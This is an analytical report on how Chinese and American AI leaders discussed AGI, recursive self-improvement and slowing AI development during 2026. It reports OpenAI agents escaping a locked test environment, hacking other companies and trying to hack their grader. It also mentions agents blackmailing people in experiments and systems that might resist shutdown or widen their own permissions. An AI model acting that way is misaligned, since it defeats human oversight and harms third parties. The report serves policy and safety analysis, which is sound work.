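Qian thinks that scientists who want AGI are nonetheless gaining influence, partly because the plan's list of technologies resembles what they had been saying. Ya-Qin Zhang, for example, had talked about swarms of agents in a 2025 speech on AGI. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the State Council had already made swarm intelligence a priority in its 2017 AI plan. Qian's better evidence is that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired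 by Xi Jinping. Zheng thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. The briefing shows that scientists who want AGI can reach China's leaders, but not that the leaders share their goal.

### Listings and doubts in January 2026

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax followed the next day. In a July letter to staff, which 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) published in full, Tang Jie of Zhipu described the listing as the day the company returned fully to research on foundation models, the large general models that its products run on. "Others ring the bell, we reset to zero," he wrote. He added that since "the end point is AGI", short-term profit was only scenery along the way. Zhipu's market value had by then exceeded HK$1 trillion, nearly three times Baidu's, so he had less reason to worry about profit.

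On 10 January, Tang attended AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing, with other leading developers who were aiming for AGI. He warned them that China's successful open models did not mean it had caught up with the United States, and that the gap might be widening. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years.

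### Liang Wenfeng puts robots last

Liang Wenfeng gave a much fuller account of his route in May 2026, when he spoke to potential investors in DeepSeek for almost four hours. A transcript leaked in July. Its main points are probably reliable, but its exact wording may not be, because software transcribed the recording and AI tidied the text. The document also does not mark who was speaking. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported that DeepSeek had not confirmed the transcript. But an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told a Chinese newspaper that the contents were genuine, according to 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported in June, before the leak, that Liang repeatedly told investors about his AGI goal.

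In extracts published in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang compared progress to climbing stairs. The step for 2025 was reasoning at length before answering, and for 2026 it was agents. The next would be continual learning, the ability to keep learning over a long period as people do. An employee gets better at a job over months, but users have to give an AI all the relevant background each time. Liang thought this was why AI could not yet replace employees.

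Liang expected that a model that could learn continually would be able to do everything people can do, including AI research. It could then develop its own next version. He called this a singularity but said it would be a long, gradual change. AI would only then move into robots that do housework and care for old people.

Zhang Peng's loop needs robots for the model to learn, whereas Liang planned to add a robot body at the end, after the model had learned. Liang thought starting with robots would be exhausting, and that his order was so much easier that DeepSeek's staff would not need to work overtime. He also said world models had little to do with the upper limit of intelligence, so DeepSeek would not build them. In 2024 he had listed models that handle images as one of DeepSeek's three bets on AGI, but by 2026 he considered such models useful for products and no longer part of the main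 path.

Liang's route to AGI is close to the American one. According to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), he wanted DeepSeek's next model to help its own developers before anyone else, and called this the fastest way to AGI. His idea of a gradual singularity also resembles the one in Altman's 2025 essay, but only Altman promised that intelligence would soon be almost free.

Liang took this position when DeepSeek had the equivalent of only about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series processors, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He said the company lacked the resources to train a model as large as the biggest foreign ones, which he thought would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei chips. If a shortage of chips pushed labs towards robots, DeepSeek should have been among the first to start working on them.

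### Zhipu bets on "fully self-training" models

Zhipu's public plans changed more than DeepSeek's. In his July letter, Tang named three new bets: AI that can carry out very long tasks, fully autonomous systems of agents, and self-evolution. On 31 August, Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, told analysts that AI would progress from chat to coding, agents, working alongside people, and finally "autonomous AI". None of these stages involves robots. Zhipu placed itself in the middle of the sequence, moving from coding to agents and joint work. Tang explained that coding was good training for longer tasks because a developer can easily check whether a program runs and passes its tests (可, 2026, *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑*).

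Two weeks later Zhipu explained the last stage in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange about a new fundraising round. It called its method "fully self-training" and defined it as a recursive self-improvement loop in which the next GLM model trains in an environment the previous one built. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* described the three parts of the loop.

- **Data.** Models compete with each other, check each other's answers and keep the good ones as training material.
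- **Environments.** Agents collect real tasks, attempt them, and write the tests that decide whether a later model has succeeded.
- **Infrastructure.** The model helps to rewrite the software that trains and runs it.

People still spot-check the data, so "fully" is an exaggeration. Zhipu also had a reason to sound ambitious, since it had to accept HK$714 a share in this sale, down from HK$1,588 in July.

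The notice is still better evidence than a speech, because Zhipu told the exchange how it would spend the money. It expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion and assigned roughly 60% of it to the next GLM model, the self-training system and computing power. Zhipu didn't say how much of that would go on chips it would have needed anyway, so some Chinese reports overstate the amount when they say the whole 60% was for recursive self-improvement.

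On 17 September Tang gave an example of the infrastructure part. Over two weeks, Zhipu had moved one of its models, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto Chinese-made chips and got the system to handle 3.2 times as much work as it did at the start. An agent running on a related model, GLM-5.3, did most of this, according to 吕 (2026), *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*.

Tang said the agent often got stuck because it couldn't tell why something had got worse, and rarely because it couldn't write code. A message that output had fallen by 20% doesn't identify the fault, and a full test takes hours. AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) explains that the engineers therefore built many quick, narrow checks that the agent could run itself. The agent used these to find that one data transfer was holding up other work. Fixing this cut the delay from over 30% of running time to less than 1%.

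"We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote. His caution was justified, because the agent made a model faster and cheaper to run but not more intelligent, and it started from immature software with many faults to find. People also set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every high-risk change. Tang also claimed, more ambitiously, that each finished task and its checks could help train the agent's successor. If that works, the loop would begin to affect what the models can do.

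The example also suggests that the chip shortage in Qian's explanation can push a lab towards the American kind of self-improvement as well as away from it. Zhipu's system ran on more than 100,000 Chinese chips with limited memory and slow connections between them. If software can make each chip do three times as much work, a company with too few chips has a strong reason to automate programming.

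By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang also warned of new risks for human oversight. Wu had mentioned no danger when he described the same kind of machine in 2025. Tang's warning concerned the same problem as the American warnings that autumn, but was much milder.

### From obscure idea to buzzword

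In June 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, described AI as a "long-term game" and named coding agents, multimodal AI and embodied intelligence as openings for new business (Deng, 2026, *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'*). In November, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that Yao had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

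Tencent's Yao Shunyu is easily confused with a Google DeepMind researcher whose name is spelled the same way in English. The Google researcher joined a Chinese event on recursive self-improvement by video that September. 冯 (2026), in *投资人开始堵姚顺宇*, distinguishes the two men by the last character of their names: Tencent's is 姚顺雨 and Google's is 姚顺宇.

That September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage plan for AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies took AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people thought, though he called himself an outlier in believing this. He based his view partly on earnings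 calls in which some labs talked about trying to unleash self-improvement. He also thought that Chinese labs saw themselves as fast followers who could borrow American work on alignment and security.

Some people in China were skeptical of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Qu Ao, a former member of ByteDance's Seed team, said in September that several lines of research did converge on it, but that it was "still a gimmick" for now. In 划重点KeyPoints' *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), he argued that developers had got only parts of the loop to work: an agent could write code, run it, look at the result and try again for a long time without help, but it could not yet take over the whole process of building a better model. This is close to what Tang had said about Zhipu, but more critical. By early December, 钛媒体's *RSI来了，AGI还远吗？* described RSI as the most disputed new term in AI and a fashionable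 subject for start-ups.

During 2026, Chinese and American leaders came closer to agreeing on the route to AGI, mostly because the Chinese leaders changed what they said. Some of this was a change in wording, since MiniMax and others were already automating their programming. Zhipu's spending plans and Liang's order of steps are harder to explain that way.

### Do Chinese labs believe in superintelligence?

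jacquesthibs had the impression in November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In other words, their leaders believed in AI that matches people but not in AI that far exceeds them. If this is right, it would help to explain why they talk less about losing control, since a machine about as capable as a person is easier to imagine managing.

What the leaders said that year offers some support for this. Tang called AGI the end point. Liang's staircase ends with a robot doing the housework, which is modest compared with what the American essays describe. Neither man described an intelligence far beyond any human, or said what people would do once it existed.

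Wu is the clearest exception. In a 2025 speech, he called AGI only a starting point and said Alibaba's ultimate aim was superintelligence. The judgement was therefore wrong about one of China's largest AI companies, unless he had since changed his mind. But the speech was fourteen months old by then, and people had doubted at the time that he believed what he said.

Liang didn't use the word "superintelligence", but he accepted the process that Altman and Wu expected to produce it. He expected a model that could do everything people can do to develop a more advanced one. By his description, that second model would be better than people at something, and it could work on a third. He disputed how fast this process would go, and he might also have thought that scarce chips would slow each round, but a gradual process could still pass human level later.

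Chinese writers could discuss superintelligence publicly. In August 2026, Yicai Global published *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an opinion article by Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and An Xu, an AI observer. They defined superintelligence as AI that could consistently outperform organisations of tens of thousands of top experts, and listed recursive self-improvement among four possible routes to it. They also warned that such a system might seek resources and resist being shut down, whatever its goals. Neither author runs an AI company, but their article makes it harder to blame censorship for the executives' silence.

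So the judgement fits what most Chinese lab leaders talked about in 2026 better than what they believed. Tang and Liang both wanted AI that helps build its successor, and neither gave a reason why it would stop improving at human level.

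## 2026: American leaders return to warnings and call for a slower pace

In January 2026, Dario Amodei followed his 2024 essay on AI's benefits with one on its dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He began with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei wrote that humanity was about to gain "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its social and political systems were mature enough to use it.

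Amodei had warned about AI throughout 2024 and 2025, so his essay didn't mark a change among American leaders. OpenAI was still softening its message. In April and May, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked for more restraint in warnings about AI, and Sam Altman retreated from his earlier predictions of job losses.

In June, Amodei rejected the view of some people in the industry that AI needed better marketing. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the public was worried because the risks were real, and that he had a duty to keep talking about them. By mid-September, Altman had publicly agreed with him that AI development should slow down.

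### Asking for a regulator

In his June essay, Amodei also called for much tougher rules than he had supported before. Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could have burdened companies with paperwork and missed the real risks. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model he thought was skilled enough at hacking to threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

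He now wanted the government to regulate the most powerful models like aircraft. Outside testers would examine them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. He added that AI might soon be more like nuclear material than aircraft, and need even stricter rules.

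Days later, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Axios reported that officials still publicly resisted an "FDA for AI" but privately admitted they couldn't leave the technology alone. Officials had started improvising rules, which gave AI companies a practical reason to ask for written ones.

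By mid-July three leaders had each proposed a regulator, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

- Amodei's model was the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block a release outright.
- Demis Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the body that American brokerage firms fund and the government oversees. Its reviews would be voluntary at first.
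- Altman wanted an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would use access to models and markets as leverage.

Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point". Altman's own proposal revived an idea he had put to the Senate in 2023 and dropped by 2025.

### An escape, a letter and a resignation

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had stopped training the model. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of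 AI development" so that society had time to strengthen its defences.

A week later, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own lab.

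The employees didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed their statement in equally conditional terms, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others, so each one keeps going. Altman had described much the same problem in July 2025 as a reason to keep building, saying that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would. A year later, OpenAI treated it as a reason to ask the government for help.

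Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the whole approach. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions" and that he was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom", according to Semafor.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The first post drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

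In another post, Coxon said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding language for the press but expressed fear in private. If so, the optimistic essays of 2024 and 2025 understated their writers' fears. Coxon was only one departing employee and named nobody, but had worked at both companies and had no product to sell.

### The case for slowing down

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The opening resembles his 2024 essay. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. He then wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would check that they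 had.

He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the July breach. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

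Readers can check that forecast between March and September 2027, which makes it more useful than most warnings about AI. But Amodei said only that such a swarm *could* have this ability by then, so if nothing happens, that wouldn't prove him wrong.

He also explained why he hadn't favoured a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn what could go wrong by studying the models, and an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk.

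This is a good argument about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time too. Amodei had complained in June that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. If lawmakers are that slow, a delay in 2023 would have given them time to write the laws he was now asking for.

His plan had three steps.

1. **Evaluators inside the labs.** Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. By Parekh's account, they would also be free to publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
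2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies and governments would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Amodei preferred "checkpoints". A model that could break out of common test environments, for example, would need certified safety properties before its release. Companies might also need a waiver from competition law, because rivals aren't normally allowed to agree to slow down together.
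3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** Amodei thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible. Shared testing before release would be hard to enforce. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles, was barely possible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

### How the lead over China limits the slowdown

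In his plan, Amodei treats China both as a future partner and as the reason Americans can't slow down very much. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that if China took the lead in AI, America and everyone else would be in "grave danger". He wrote that Chinese projects would take risks with control of AI that American companies were avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, the projects could give China military dominance over democracies. Any American slowdown therefore had to be "limited by the lead" over China.

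Amodei wanted to make that lead as large as possible. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He also wanted a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

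Amodei wanted a year or two for extra safety work. If Chinese labs didn't slow down, American labs with a nine-month lead could spend a total of nine months on that work before losing the lead. In January 2025, the Chinese researchers and investors who met to discuss DeepSeek put the gap at three to nine months. If it was still about that size in September 2026, American companies couldn't get the time Amodei wanted by coordinating among themselves.

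They would also need chip controls that slowed Chinese labs, or an agreement with Beijing, and the controls make an agreement less likely. The missile treaties Amodei cites are a partial answer, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed them while competing fiercely. But each side had missiles the other wanted limited, and Amodei didn't offer to relax chip controls in return for Chinese restraint.

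In 2024 and 2025, American leaders had mostly talked about abundance to some audiences and about China to others. In 2026, Amodei combined both subjects with his warnings in a single argument. He said AI development should not stop, because it could lead to cures, but should slow down because of the danger, by an amount that depended on the lead over China. He had held the views behind this argument for at least two years, but had never before used the lead over China to set a limit on caution.

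### Agreement within a day

Altman replied the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk backed Amodei's call that day too (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Parekh also lists Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

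The executives could agree to "pace the frontier" without committing to any particular speed. Two of OpenAI's decisions are more informative. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators and said it wouldn't go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Delaying a listing is expensive, but a company may have several reasons to do it. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares.

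Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. President Trump responded that whoever wins AI, wins.

### The November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law. The outline had five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

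However good AI becomes at research, a 60-day wait would allow at most six such jumps a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Evaluators would have time to study each model before the company used it to help develop the next one. But a company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count as "much stronger". Parekh wrote that in September Amodei had considered limits on labs' internal use of AI easier to game than checkpoints. By November, however, Amodei was proposing such a limit.

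Amodei still thought that a pause was neither possible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic had started to follow the framework voluntarily and was already working with embedded evaluators. Amodei hoped to formalise the framework's other first steps over time. The White House had also recommended similar measures to the industry in the Accord on Super Intelligence.

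Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wanted companies that followed the federal rules to remain liable in court for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points and supported the three bills on chip exports that Amodei backed.

Mowshowitz was less impressed by the reasoning behind the plan. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small", but mostly asserted this rather than arguing for it. He also defended Anthropic's place at the front of the industry by saying that rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replied that rivals also copy its speed, so leading does more harm than good if those safety practices are inadequate.

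### Who should set the pace

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei had expected this criticism, writing in September that Anthropic had long asked for regulation even when people accused it of seeking regulatory capture.

Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit Sacks's accusation well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws, and Amodei asked for neither. The requirement to admit evaluators supports Sacks better, because Anthropic had already agreed to admit them and a law would put the same burden on its competitors.

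Dave Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, made a related complaint but wanted the government to do more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepted that Amodei was sincere but noted that every proposal would benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf pointed out that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it.

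Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argued that an evaluator doing similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that salary would eventually apply for a job there, while an evaluator paid as much as Anthropic's staff would probably depend on the same investors as the company. Karpf thought the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

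Amodei had partly answered him in the September essay, which called on governments to require evaluators at the other leading companies. The November outline would require them by law, but that doesn't determine who pays the evaluators or stop the labs from hiring them afterwards.

### Whether slowing down helps China

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thought Amodei's claim about a Chinese lead was "more asserted than demonstrated". In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he asked what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country could have the best model while its rival had more robots, factories or energy. Military drones also need minerals, components and trained engineers, which a country doesn't gain by scoring higher on a benchmark.

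Amodei had made part of the missing argument in June. He imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on drone manufacture and another ten million on military strategy. In that scenario, a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison may hold for a three-year gap, but if China gets ahead, its lead is more likely to be a few months, and the comparison is very little help in judging a lead that short.

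Bauschard also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI would escape human control but assuming it would obey the Chinese state. This is unfair, since Amodei had described both possibilities. Another of Bauschard's points is harder to answer. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might act against Taiwan or American AI projects before that happened. A large lead would give Americans time for safety work, but it could also start the conflict that Amodei wanted to deter.

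*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) objected to Amodei's claim that American companies were "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese ones would run. Amodei offered no evidence about Chinese developers, and in the same essay he described how an American company lost control of its agents. Amodei also told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", though he thought the two countries could agree to ban AI-assisted biological weapons.

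Other critics thought he was too soft. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win at AI by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on, and that the plan would hurt America's chances of both. People had downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models three billion times in six months.

Amodei's rule against slowing by more than the lead applies only to the race for superintelligence. Willison noted that Anthropic said that summer it had never called for a ban on open models. But in June Amodei had wanted the government to be able to reverse a model's release, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Leavy is right that this power would burden American open models more than closed ones.

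Leavy's case on superintelligence depends on how close China is. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026), Vagle argued that people who expect China to win if America slows down have misjudged China's capabilities. The title refers to a scare of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had many more long-range missiles than the United States. If the comparison is right, American companies can slow down more than Leavy thinks. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, took a position between Leavy's and Vagle's in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), arguing that Washington could consider slowing down but had to make a serious effort to get China to do the same.

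### Comparing 2026 with 2023

Largely the same people called for caution in 2026 as in 2023. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk had signed that year's call for a pause. The main addition was Nadella, who had played down AGI in 2023. Zuckerberg and Huang did not join the calls in either year. The pressure came from different groups, however. A non-profit organised the extinction statement, and many university scientists signed it. In 2026, the labs' own employees spoke up before most of the chief executives did.

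In 2026 the leaders could also point to something that had already happened. In 2023 they warned about machines that didn't exist yet and didn't explain how extinction might happen. The botnet Amodei warned about would be a much smaller disaster than extinction, but he based the warning on an incident from seven weeks earlier and gave a date for the disaster.

None of these leaders returned to exactly the remedy they had supported in 2023. Altman didn't revive his 2023 proposal for federal licences, which he had turned against by 2025. Days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety requirements. This clearly reversed Altman's 2025 position, but safety requirements, unlike licences, can apply without a company needing permission to operate. Amodei moved further. In 2023 he had doubted the value of a delay, but he now asked for a legal limit on the pace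 of AI development.

The biggest change from the American leaders' earlier warnings was in how they dealt with China. The 2023 extinction statement named no country, and several Chinese scientists signed it alongside the American executives. In 2026 Amodei published the most detailed plan of any of the American leaders, less than two weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington. He asked for China's cooperation but still treated it as an adversary, calling for tighter chip controls in the same essay.

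## September to December 2026: Chinese executives, advisers and officials answer

Dario Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI down on Saturday 12 September 2026, and by Monday two Chinese ministries had condemned it. Most Chinese company heads didn't answer, and those who did took longer. Executives, government advisers and ministries objected to different parts of the proposal, and some objected more to what Amodei wrote about China than to slowing down.

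### Eric Xu wants to catch up first

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave the clearest answer of any Chinese executive. According to 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), an October report on a Chinese technology site, Xu thought people in China probably had a much weaker sense of AI's risks than those in the American industry. He said Chinese developers' priority was to catch up, and that once their models were good enough, they would feel the dangers of the most advanced AI for themselves and reach the same judgement as the leading American companies.

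Xu did not call the danger imaginary, and he also said the industry had to balance developing AI with controlling its risks. His disagreement with Amodei is about timing. In 2026 Xu said Chinese models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, and Amodei had said nearly the same about the models of 2023.

But a company can learn from someone else's accident. Three days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a writer on a Communist Party website explained the case to Chinese readers. Xu is partly right, because a lab needs a strong model of its own to study such behaviour closely or test a remedy. But his plan has no end point, because American models keep improving while Chinese ones catch up. If Chinese labs do catch up, they will start safety work only when their models are already dangerous.

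Some Chinese labs may be close to the American frontier. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Qi also quotes JPMorgan analysts, who placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 close to the frontier but thought the United States still led in capability. If Xu is right, the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu should soon begin to sound like Amodei. Tang Jie's mild warning in November about human oversight of self-improving AI fits that prediction, but it is only one founder's remark.

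Huawei also makes AI chips, so it stands to gain if Chinese labs hurry to catch up.

### Silence from the model developers

The people whose models compete most directly with Anthropic's were quieter than Xu. Press coverage of the debate over the American call seems to contain no reply from Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Zhang Peng or Tang of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Yan Junjie of MiniMax, or Tencent's leaders. Puel (2026) wrote in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, nine days after Amodei's essay, that Chinese technology bosses had stayed discreet about AI's runaway development, unlike their American counterparts. *Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, quoted ten Chinese analysts and researchers on the subject that week, none of whom ran a company that develops large models.

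No Chinese executive agreed with Amodei in public, because that would have meant siding with a man who wanted Washington to cut off Chinese labs' chip supply, days after the Chinese government had condemned him. Joining in the condemnation would have been safe, but no executive did that either, perhaps because they had customers abroad to think about or saw nothing to gain from an argument among Americans. We can't tell from their silence whether they thought Amodei was wrong about the danger.

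### "Development is paramount"

Government advisers were more willing to talk. On 30 November Amodei and Sam Altman each published a new essay about the pace of AI, and two days later a panel discussed the subject at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The *South China Morning Post* reported the discussion on 3 December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relay its account. The "leaders" in Kanchwala's title are senior academics and heads of research institutes, not company executives.

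Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he told the forum. He didn't want regulators to hold it back because of one worry or another, and thought they should concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy.

As an exception, Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This exception is large, because an AI that redesigns itself without human help could well do both. Amodei had just proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so both men wanted to restrict some of the same systems. But Gao would restrict a system once it showed these abilities, while Amodei would slow down every leading developer before any of them built one.

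Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and moderated the panel, warned that the companies building the best models might not know in advance when one would cross the limits they had set for it. This is a problem for Gao's approach, because a regulator who restricts only the dangerous systems may identify them too late. Xue was the most cautious speaker on the panel, but neither Kanchwala nor Faisal reports that he called for a slowdown, so he can't be counted as a supporter of Amodei's.

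Gong Ke, who runs an institute on China's AI development strategy, objected to the people making the proposal. He wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, to set the pace of AI. But the American executives were complaining largely about market forces, since each lab says it can't slow down while its competitors keep going. Gong also compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. That comparison supports more control than he seemed to want, because regulators certify a new airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. Amodei had used the same comparison in June to argue that the government should be able to block a model's release.

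Gong also wanted companies to be required to report AI incidents. He and the other panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, so they treated Amodei's subject as a real issue.

### Fang Binxing's four rules

Twelve days before the Hong Kong panel, Fang Binxing, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, explained to a conference on large models how an AI might escape control. According to *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), a report on the state news site 光明网, he was less worried about faulty technology than about AI agents that work properly and do things nobody authorised. He cited OpenAI's escaped agents and experiments in which AI agents had blackmailed people.

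Fang saw no evidence that AI is conscious, but he thought it could resist human control without being conscious. In his view, an agent that can plan may give its goal more weight than the rules around it. It will then treat a rule, or a person trying to intervene, as an obstacle to get round.

He blamed this partly on how developers train agents. In older methods, a program compares the model's output with a standard answer and adjusts the model to reduce the difference, so the model stays close to known examples. In reinforcement learning, the program rewards the model mainly for a good result and much less for how it got there. If an agent can score higher by breaking a safety rule, training may teach it to break the rule. Developers used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek's R1 and most of the agents that followed it.

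Fang proposed four limits on what an AI may do.

- It may make its own plans, but not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself, but not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources, but not set up a loop in which it keeps acquiring more.
- It may use tools, but not widen its own permissions.

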